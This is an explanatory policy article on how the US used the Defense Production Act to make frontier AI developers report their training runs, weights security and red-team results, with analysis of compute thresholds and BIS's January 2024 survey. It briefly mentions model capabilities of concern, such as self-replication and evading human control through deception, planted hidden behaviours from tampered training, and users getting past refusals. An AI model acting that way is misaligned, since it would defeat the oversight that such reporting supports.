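# Reporting of frontier AI training runs under the Defense Production Act, 2023–2026

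## The Defense Production Act and its power to demand information

In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden instructed the United States government to make companies report on the largest AI models they were training. The legal basis for the requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct, finance and survey private industry for the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industry surveys, sent AI developers a mandatory questionnaire on 26 January 2024. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and permanent (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, and the government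 later issued an order that relies on developers giving access voluntarily.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, which is why the government wanted to know how companies guard them. A training run is the computation that learns the weights from data. BIS defined it to include both pre-training, the first long run, and fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a model that already works. The size of a run is measured in operations, which are single calculations on whole or decimal numbers; multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two. The main reporting threshold was 10^26 operations. A computing cluster running at a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second would reach it in a million seconds, or about twelve days. In red-team testing, people act as attackers, for example by trying to get a model to help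 with a biological weapon or to break into software, and record how far it goes.

### What the Act lets a president do

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 so the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*, also from the Service, traces the Act to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Three of the original seven titles are still in use, and most of their provisions expire unless Congress renews them.

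Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. In practice, an agency puts a priority rating and a delivery date on the purchase order. The president can also control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, but only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. Administrations have used Title I for vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic and for deliveries of baby formula.

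Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for companies that expand production. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In April 2026 President Trump invoked Title III to increase the supply of natural gas.

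Title VII contains the Act's general provisions, including definitions, rules for voluntary agreements among companies, a reserve of business executives whom the government can call into service, and a power to block certain corporate transactions. It also contains section 705, the power to demand information, which the AI reporting relied on. A company that receives a demand under section 705 has to answer questions, produce records or let inspectors in. The section does not require the company to build or sell anything, and it does not allow the president to stop a training run or block a model's release.

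### Section 705, piece by piece

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand information from "any person". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, that includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, any other organised group, and state and local governments. BIS interprets the term to include universities, charities, labour unions and other federal agencies as well. The recipient does not need to have a government contract, so the president can demand information from an AI laboratory that has never sold anything to the Pentagon.

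The Act lets the president obtain information, require people to submit reports and keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The reporting and record-keeping powers mean the government can require a company to create new documents as well as hand over existing ones.

The president may demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation binds everyone who fits its description, while a subpoena goes to a named recipient. "Or otherwise" allows less formal methods, and the usual one has been a questionnaire with a deadline.

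The information demanded must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. The section did not mention studies of industry until 2003, although Commerce had been sending compulsory surveys under it since the mid-1980s. That year Congress added a sentence specifying that the president's authority "includes" obtaining information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS has treated the amendment as confirming a power it already had. The main legal dispute over the reporting became whether such a study can extend to the safety of AI models.

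The president must issue regulations ensuring that the power to demand information is used only after a competent official has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. A company can also usually send certified copies and keep its original records on its premises, and a witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer.

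Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces, on conviction, a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was raised from $1,000 in 1992 and has not changed since. A $10,000 fine is not much of a deterrent to a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The prison term is more serious, at least for the individual who decides to refuse, and so is civil enforcement. If someone defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt, for which Section 705 does not specify an amount.

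Under the confidentiality rule, officials may not publish or disclose information that the president deems confidential or for which the supplier requests confidential treatment. An official who willfully does so faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer. An exception allows disclosure, even without the company's consent, if the president decides that keeping the information secret would harm the national defense. The rule also does not keep answers inside one agency. BIS has promised survey recipients that it will not share their data outside government except in aggregate, but that promise does not cover sharing with other government departments.

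### How far "national defense" stretches

The industry studies must concern support for the national defense, so their scope depends on how the act defines that phrase. In 1953 Congress amended the definition to mention construction, stockpiling and military assistance to foreign nations. It added space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to other countries in 2009. The definition also covers military and energy production and "any directly related activity". A bill in the present Congress would add housing.

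The Act's broadest definition is that of critical infrastructure, which covers systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security. National security here includes the economy and public health or safety. Executive Order 14110 used very similar language in 2023, defining the AI models it addressed partly by the risk they could pose to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety".

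The government can use this power without a war or a declared emergency. The Act's "domestic industrial base" consists of sources that supply, or could reasonably be expected to supply, defense needs in peacetime as well as in a crisis. The term was "domestic defense industrial base" until Congress removed the word "defense" in 2009. The Act's *Declaration of policy* in the U.S. Code also links the country's security to industry's ability to prepare for natural disasters and terrorism as well as military conflict. This language gives a government lawyer ample support for connecting a commercial technology to national defense, but it is harder to show that a particular question helps to administer the Act.

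### From the president to a BIS questionnaire

Section 705 gives its powers to the president, and they pass down to BIS through *Executive Order 13603*, which President Obama signed on 16 March 2012. The law firm Covington & Burling calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the Act in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026). President Trump amended the order in March 2026 through the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, but the change concerns authority over energy supplies.

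Two sections of the 2012 order matter for surveys. Section 104 instructs the Secretary of Commerce to assess whether industry can support the national defense and to recommend ways to make particular industries more competitive. Section 802 delegates the president's Title VII powers to the heads of agencies for the tasks the order gives them, and allows them to delegate those powers further. Commerce delegated its powers to BIS.

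The passage on subpoenas in section 802 lists the order's provisions on priorities and financing and a couple of narrower functions, but not the industry analyses of section 104. The list begins with "shall include", so it may not be exhaustive, and BIS's own regulations provide for subpoenas in any case.

Those regulations are part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS issued them in the Federal Register (2015), after a consultation that drew two comments, one of them mostly about insurance law. They put into writing a procedure that BIS had largely been following already:

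- Before sending a survey, BIS must establish its scope and purpose, confirm that both fall within its powers under the Act, and check that it does not already have access to adequate data. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork, must also approve the questions.
- Each recipient gets a letter with a deadline. BIS may grant extensions, generally of no more than two weeks, and asking for one does not stop the clock.
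- A company that gives totals where BIS asked for specifics has not complied. A private non-disclosure agreement with a customer or supplier is no excuse either.
- BIS may exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has been in business for less than a year, or has no connection with the subject, and it may also do so where answering would be impractical.
- If a company does not answer, BIS may issue a subpoena and the government may then go to court. Criminal prosecution for willful refusal is a separate possibility.

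BIS also deems every survey response confidential, whether or not the company asks. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, has the power to lift that protection. Part 702 has six sections in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and the 2024 AI proposal would have added a seventh.

### What BIS surveys looked like before AI

BIS's study of counterfeit electronics shows how it typically runs a survey. In June 2007 the Navy's air systems command suspected that fake and defective parts were getting into weapons and asked BIS to find out how many. BIS staff visited depots and manufacturers, tested draft questions on companies, and then sent five related questionnaires of about 80 questions each to component makers, distributors, circuit board assemblers, defense contractors and Defense Department organisations. BIS asked each recipient how many counterfeits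 it had encountered between 2005 and 2008, how it tested its stock, and whom it contacted when it found a counterfeit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) reports answers from 387 organisations, of which 39 percent had encountered counterfeits. The survey was compulsory and gave the Navy figures on a problem for which it had previously had anecdotes. The number of incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. Some of that increase may reflect better detection and record-keeping, as BIS acknowledged when discussing the manufacturers' figures. The study recommended a central federal system for reporting counterfeits, changes to government purchasing rules, and clearer legal guidance for industry.

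A 2011 survey of telecommunications networks is closer to what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later did with AI. The Defense Department wanted to understand the risks in the commercial networks it depends on. The BIS *Supporting Statement* for the project describes a planned "one-time only" survey of about 900 companies, with an estimated 14 hours of work for each. It also says there had been about 42 such assessments over the previous 20 years.

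The questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*, opened with a notice that the law required a response and that failing to comply could bring the fine and prison term. Its questions covered installed equipment, software updates, counterfeit parts, "unauthorized electronic hardware", and security and "anomalies" in network operations. A Bloomberg story, which the Washington Examiner ran as *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware*, described the survey as a hunt for Chinese cyber-spying.

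Two trade associations, CTIA and the U.S. Telecom Association, objected in a letter of 8 June to the Commerce Secretary, which is quoted in Fierce Network's *Commerce Department probed carriers over Chinese equipment security concerns*. They complained that nobody had explained how the government would use and share the data, and that Commerce had chosen to compel answers under the Act when carriers had traditionally given information voluntarily. In the end 89 network operators supplied information, according to the summary of the study in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*. The full report went only to authorised staff in the Defense Department and selected agencies.

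Compulsory questions about security had been asked, and had drawn complaints, before 2024. The bigger change in the 2024 proposal was its timing. BIS had called its surveys "one-time exercises" in 2015, and the two described here mostly asked about past years. Under the proposal, AI developers would have reported every quarter, including on training runs planned for the next six months, and would have had to hand over red-team test results. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the AI thresholds, compared with 387 respondents to its survey on counterfeit parts. With so few companies, an industry-wide average would have been of little use, and the government would have read each developer's answers individually. BIS still planned to collect them under its existing paperwork clearance for industrial base surveys, number 0694-0119, which it had also used for the telephone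 companies.

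## What Executive Order 14110 required and which training runs it covered

Before President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers, his administration sought voluntary commitments from them. The White House called in the companies' chief executives in May 2023, and the companies announced a set of safety commitments in July. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, said in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that the companies had agreed to run independent red-team tests on their systems before release, to look for bias and discrimination as well as security threats, and to publish a report on each system they released. By June 2024, 15 American companies had made the commitments.

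The companies made their commitments to the public as well as to the president, and they did not have to send the government anything before publishing. Buchanan thought they had kept their word on publishing, and pointed to the lengthy reports that accompanied Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. Each company decided how much detail to give. In Buchanan's account, the October order built on the commitments by using the "wartime authority" of the Defense Production Act to check that companies were running the tests. It also compelled them to give the government "much more detailed safety testing information", separately from what they published.

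Buchanan has been less explicit about why the drafters chose this statute, but the interview suggests that they had few alternatives. The government had no authority to require companies to tell the public about their training data or to make AI systems more secure. Buchanan said that what the government could compel was "ultimately a congressional question" and that the White House was using its existing executive powers as fully as it could.

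At a think-tank event that December, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said the Defense Department had funded much of the early work on nuclear technology, space and the internet, so the government understood those technologies from the inside. But private companies had paid for modern AI, and the government had "very little control" over what they released. A power to demand information fits that problem quite well. Buchanan also called the administration's approach "light touch" and denied that it amounted to regulation. That is hard to reconcile with compulsory reports, although the order did leave companies free to build what they liked.

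The idea of applying the Act to AI predates the order. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where Buchanan had been a senior fellow, argued that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial" and cited a 2020 paper by Buchanan. People around Buchanan therefore knew of the idea, though that does not prove the drafters took it from them.

Critics in Congress objected to the involvement of RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the government. A letter to its president, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Neither statement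 shows who proposed using the Act.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed on 1 November 2023, instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting requirement within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. Companies had nothing to file until Commerce told them to, and BIS sent its questionnaire two days before the deadline. The stated purpose was to make sure, and to check, that "safe, reliable, and effective AI" would always be available, for national defense and critical infrastructure among other uses. Safety is a less obvious concern than continuous availability for a law about industrial supply.

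The requirement applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. So a company might have to report before it had trained anything. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", whereas BIS's earlier surveys were one-time. The order listed three classes of information to report.

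Companies had to report any current or planned activities related to training, developing or producing these models. That included the physical and cyber protections they used to keep sophisticated attackers from interfering with training. An attacker who can alter the training data or code may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in the finished model, so the training process needs its own protection, separate from that of the finished model.

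Companies also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how they were protected. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for example when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's machines. The order set no minimum security standard, so a company with weak protections could comply by describing them accurately.

Finally, companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the results. The tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. But the order gave NIST 270 days to write the guidance, until 26 July 2024, so reporting was due to start about six months before the guidance existed. For the interval, the order listed the tests whose results companies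 had to include:

- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it can copy itself or spread

This list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions all three. More importantly, the interim list covered only testing "that the company has conducted", and nothing in section 4.2 required a company to run a test. A developer that had run none could comply by telling the government so. Buchanan's description of the order as a way to make sure companies did their safety tests is accurate in the indirect sense that a company that skipped them had to admit it.

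Buchanan also told the Washington AI Network that companies had to hand over the test information before releasing their systems. Section 4.2 sets no such deadline and leaves the timing of reports to Commerce. It did require companies to report planned activities, so it can be read as requiring notice before training, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) summarises it that way.

The order did not require companies to hand over model weights, training data or training logs, or to get permission before training. Commerce might have read "any ongoing or planned activities" broadly enough to ask about data, but the order did not require it to. The government would mostly have received the company's own description of its model, and section 4.2 gave it no way to check the results by testing the model itself.

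### What cluster owners had to report

A separate requirement covered computing clusters, sets of networked machines that can train a model together. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and computing power. Owners did not have to explain what the machines were for, so the requirement covered data centres that only rented out computing power as well as AI laboratories.

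The government can partly check developers' reports against reports on clusters. If a company declares a huge cluster but no large training run, officials have a reason to ask how it is using the machines. Developers also buy and install hardware months before they finish a model, so cluster reports give early warning of where large runs will happen.

Section 4.2(c) of the order contained a separate reporting plan. It instructed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their machines. The plan relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, and on a declared emergency over foreign cyberattacks. A foreign customer's model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster above the size threshold. The Defense Production Act requirement used the same main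 thresholds, but exceeding either one was enough to trigger reporting.

### The definition and the thresholds

*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning without people labelling each example), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

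The definition gives three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents still counts if it has the underlying ability. This makes sense because users sometimes get around refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

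The trouble with this definition is that a company cannot apply it in advance. Nobody knows exactly how good a model will be at virology before training it. Section 4.2(b) dealt with this by having the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions that would decide which models and clusters were covered. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the conditions regularly. Until Commerce set its own, these applied:

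- Any model that used more than 10^26 operations in training.
- Any model that learned primarily from biological sequence data and used more than 10^23 operations.
- Any cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the main one. Section 4.2 does not explain why, but models of DNA and proteins tend to be much smaller than chatbots, and the concern about biological weapons applies to them directly. The order defines neither "primarily" nor "biological sequence data", so a developer that mixed genomes with a large amount of ordinary text would have had to judge for itself whether the lower threshold applied.

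The biological threshold also doesn't fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A biology model with a few billion parameters could pass 10^23 operations if its developer trained it on enough data. It would be too small to meet the definition, yet section 4.2(b) told Commerce to require compliance for "any model" above the threshold. Applying the threshold to models of any size seems closer to what the drafters wanted, since the definition would otherwise exclude many of the models that the lower threshold was apparently meant to cover.

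The networking condition for clusters distinguishes machines that can train one model together from machines that are only in the same building. Chips constantly exchange updates to the weights during training, so slow connections leave them idle. BIS proposed a different cluster definition in September 2024.

### Working out the numbers

For a language model, the number of operations in pre-training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Each weight requires about six operations per token. Two are for predicting the next token, when the computer multiplies by the weight and adds the result to a running total, and about four are for working out how to adjust the weight afterwards.

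Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, arrives at the same figure, which is 38 percent of the main threshold. One of the largest openly available models of 2024 was therefore well below the threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches the biological threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

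A cluster just large enough to meet the cluster threshold would need 11.6 days to reach the main model threshold of 10^26 operations if every chip worked at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, a realistic figure for a large run, the same cluster would need 29 days.

An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip when Biden signed the order, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would be enough. The order does not specify a number format, so either count could apply.

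Measured in 16-bit operations, the order's cluster threshold was higher than the capacity of any cluster known to exist at the time. In Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, the first to reach that level, about 100,000 H100-equivalents, was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024. The largest known site now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If the whole site could work on a single run at 40 percent utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations in less than two days.

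A cluster below the reporting threshold can also reach 10^26 operations, given enough time. One with a tenth of the threshold capacity would take about 289 days (nine and a half months) at 40 percent utilisation. Epoch AI has estimated that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, partly because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. So a cluster with slightly more than a tenth of the threshold capacity, or anything larger up to the threshold, could train a reportable model within that limit without being reportable itself. A developer could also spread a run over several sites, each below the threshold. In both cases the developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would have lost its independent check.

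### Is the number of operations a good test?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) argues for a threshold based on compute (computing power, or the total operations used) because bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Compute is also easier to measure than the quality of a data set or an algorithm. A company knows how many chips it plans to use and for how long, so it can tell before it starts whether it will have to report.

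California's later AI law defines which companies count as frontier developers. When the state's Department of Technology considers updating that definition, it must take into account how well a company can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the definition will apply.

Epoch AI has some direct evidence on how closely performance tracks compute. It estimates the size of undisclosed training runs from benchmark scores, and it tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, predicting each model's figure from the others. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model trained with about 10^24 operations, for which the method estimated 4.6 times as many.

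An average error of about two is tolerable for a filter meant mainly to separate the largest runs from the rest. But the test used only a handful of models, and Epoch deliberately calibrated the method on recent, efficient ones. The relationship changes over time, and critics of compute thresholds mostly focus on that change.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers can get the same capability from fewer operations as they improve their algorithms, data and model designs. A fixed threshold will therefore miss models that are as capable as the ones it used to catch. The paper adds that there is no clear agreement on how to count operations for different types of system. Among the largest models, more training may also bring little extra capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI pre-trained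 Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The article mentions a suspicion that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

The order addressed this by instructing Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Commerce could have lowered the threshold as efficiency improved. But it would also have been under pressure to raise it, because the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing and officials have to read the reports. I know of no single number of operations that would resolve both problems.

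Distillation creates a different gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the operations. On the natural reading of section 4.2, the operations used to train the large model do not count towards the small one's total. This matters little if one US company trains both, because it has to report the large model anyway. But if the large model is foreign, or another company has published its weights, the government may receive no report on either model.

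Section 4.2 does not settle whether the total should include the operations a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at solving problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts takes much of the computation. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because the known relationship between compute and performance applies to that stage and because developers would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. BIS included fine-tuning in its proposed rule.

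Later events favour BIS's choice, because a count that stops at pre-training would leave out one of the main sources of recent progress. Heim and Koessler were writing in May 2024. That September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

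Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. Generating 10,000 tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^15 operations, at two per parameter per token. A user with a hard problem can pay for thousands of such attempts and keep the best one. This computation doesn't count towards a training threshold, even if it lets a model do something dangerous that it could not do in a single quick answer. The cluster requirement partly filled this gap, because machines that can train large models can also run them at scale, and owners had to report such machines regardless of their use.

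Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the approach "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and treats it as a way to select models for closer attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* assigns different functions to thresholds for compute, capability and risk. On this view, the government would use compute to choose which models to examine, then use capability tests to judge whether those models are a concern.

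That defence works well for a reporting requirement. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer only has to file some reports. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and the order had no quick way to correct it because its interim conditions contained no trigger based on capability. The European Union's AI Act does have such a trigger. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it lets officials add smaller models case by case. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, recommends this kind of flexibility for the United States. California and New York have both adopted the 10^26 threshold without that flexibility.

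### How many models have passed 10^26

The order's main threshold was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI calculated that the largest models would cross the threshold in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year, but as of October 2024 its *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model above the threshold.

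The first model above the main threshold was xAI's Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, less than a month after President Trump revoked the order. As far as public estimates show, no company released a model above that threshold while the order was in force.

Companies may still have had runs to report. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at 40 percent utilisation, would need 133 days for a run as large as Grok-3's, so xAI almost certainly did much of the training before the revocation. The order also covered planned runs and models that companies had not made public, while Epoch counts only publicly known models.

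| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Multiple of 10^26 | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 | High precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
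| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 | Not given |

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is uncertain and ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may have fallen below the threshold. Another eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

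Forecasters in the same period expected the count to rise quickly. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections are highly uncertain. The 2027 figure ranges from about 10 models in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many compete near the frontier. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), estimated a median of 81 models by the end of 2028 and warned that so many models could strain the agencies that have to monitor them.

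These figures count models, but the order required companies to report, and one company can train several models a year. Epoch also counts a base model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model. BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies could therefore stay roughly right for some time even as the number of reports grew.

There is much less data on actual counts for 2026. In May, Sexton wrote that only "a handful" of models had probably passed 10^26 operations, but relied on Epoch's data from 2025. In September, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. Epoch also finds that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held after Grok 4, the largest runs of November 2026 would have used around 4 × 10^27 operations, or 40 times the order's threshold. Developers may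 have put their computing power into experiments and reinforcement learning instead, in which case the true figure is lower. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the leading companies no longer publish enough information to estimate training compute, and the rule that would have required them to report it to the government never took effect.

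## The mandatory survey of January 2024

BIS compelled AI developers to report once, through a survey it sent on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS had to include companies that only had plans because hardly any finished model qualified, as it acknowledged in the Federal Register that September.

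### What officials announced

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey the same day at a Hoover Institution event. She said companies would have to tell Commerce "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results so officials could review them. Wired reported the remarks, and Techstrong repeated them in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*.

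Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information" with Commerce and must also report large computing clusters. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Buchanan as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar".

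Both Raimondo and Buchanan made the requirement sound stronger than it was. "Every time" suggests a standing duty to report each new language model, but a survey collects answers once. BIS seems to have seen this survey the same way, since its September proposal would have required companies that had completed it to start reporting any changes since then. Section 4.2 also set no safety standard for releasing a model, and Boak noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard even for the tests.

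It is also unclear whether every owner of a large cluster had to answer. BIS later described the recipients only as companies developing or planning models. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order, noted that Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters. A company that only rented out computing power may not have received the survey. The White House counted both reporting requirements as implemented, while Stanford HAI rated them "in progress", partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply.

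Outsiders took months to work out that BIS had already sent the survey. On the day it went out, the law firm Akin wrote in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) that the administration was "preparing to use" the Act. BIS gave the survey's date in its September proposal. Lawyers concluded only after that, in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, that the White House had apparently been referring to a survey in January.

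### How BIS could send it so quickly

BIS could conduct the survey without a new regulation, because section 705 allows the government to demand information by less formal means and part 702 already contained a procedure for surveys. A new rule would have taken much longer. BIS gave the public a month to comment on the rule it proposed in September, and had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal.

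The other possible delay was getting the survey approved. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a federal questionnaire unless the form carries a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to get a separate approval for each survey, which it said in a 2025 filing to OMB could take "a considerable amount of time". It now has a general clearance for industrial base surveys, number 0694-0119, which lets it use a fast-track process.

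BIS almost certainly used that clearance for the AI survey. In the same filing, it listed five surveys conducted since the clearance was last renewed, including a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment". The others covered drug ingredients, flu vaccines, older types of computer chip and microelectronics.

AI reporting was an odd fit for the general clearance. BIS described the typical survey under it as questions on things like employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, sometimes with "a few non-standard questions". It expected a company to need about 11 hours to answer. For the quarterly AI reports it proposed in September, BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to file. That is about 30 times the usual time per company, but less than 2 percent of the 308,000 hours BIS expected all its surveys to take each year. BIS therefore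 saw no need to change the estimates for the general clearance.

Two trade associations thought the estimate of 333 hours was far too low. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) cited "industry experience", and SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) cited the experience of its member companies. No company had filed a quarterly report by then, so the January survey is the most likely source of that experience. Neither association gave its own figure. Both were arguing for less frequent reports, so they had a reason to stress the burden.

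### What BIS probably asked

SIIA also gave some of the best public clues to the survey's questions. In its October 2024 letter, it referred to BIS's "initial survey" and asked for changes to the questionnaire on several topics that the proposed rule does not mention. SIIA must have learned of these topics some other way, most likely from members that had received the survey.

SIIA described benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models, as "imperfect proxies" that companies might game, and expected the preferred ones to change. It also wanted BIS to refine its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities to specify the right behaviours to look for.

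SIIA objected to "focusing on the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment, and thought it would often make more sense to ask whether a company had the right safeguards, so BIS had probably asked when a company would stop training a model or withhold its release. SIIA also argued that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for deployment, so BIS may have asked whether companies gave them that role. If so, BIS was asking how companies decide whether to go ahead with a model, whereas it usually asks about employment and supply chains. The order gave BIS some basis for these questions, since it required companies to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

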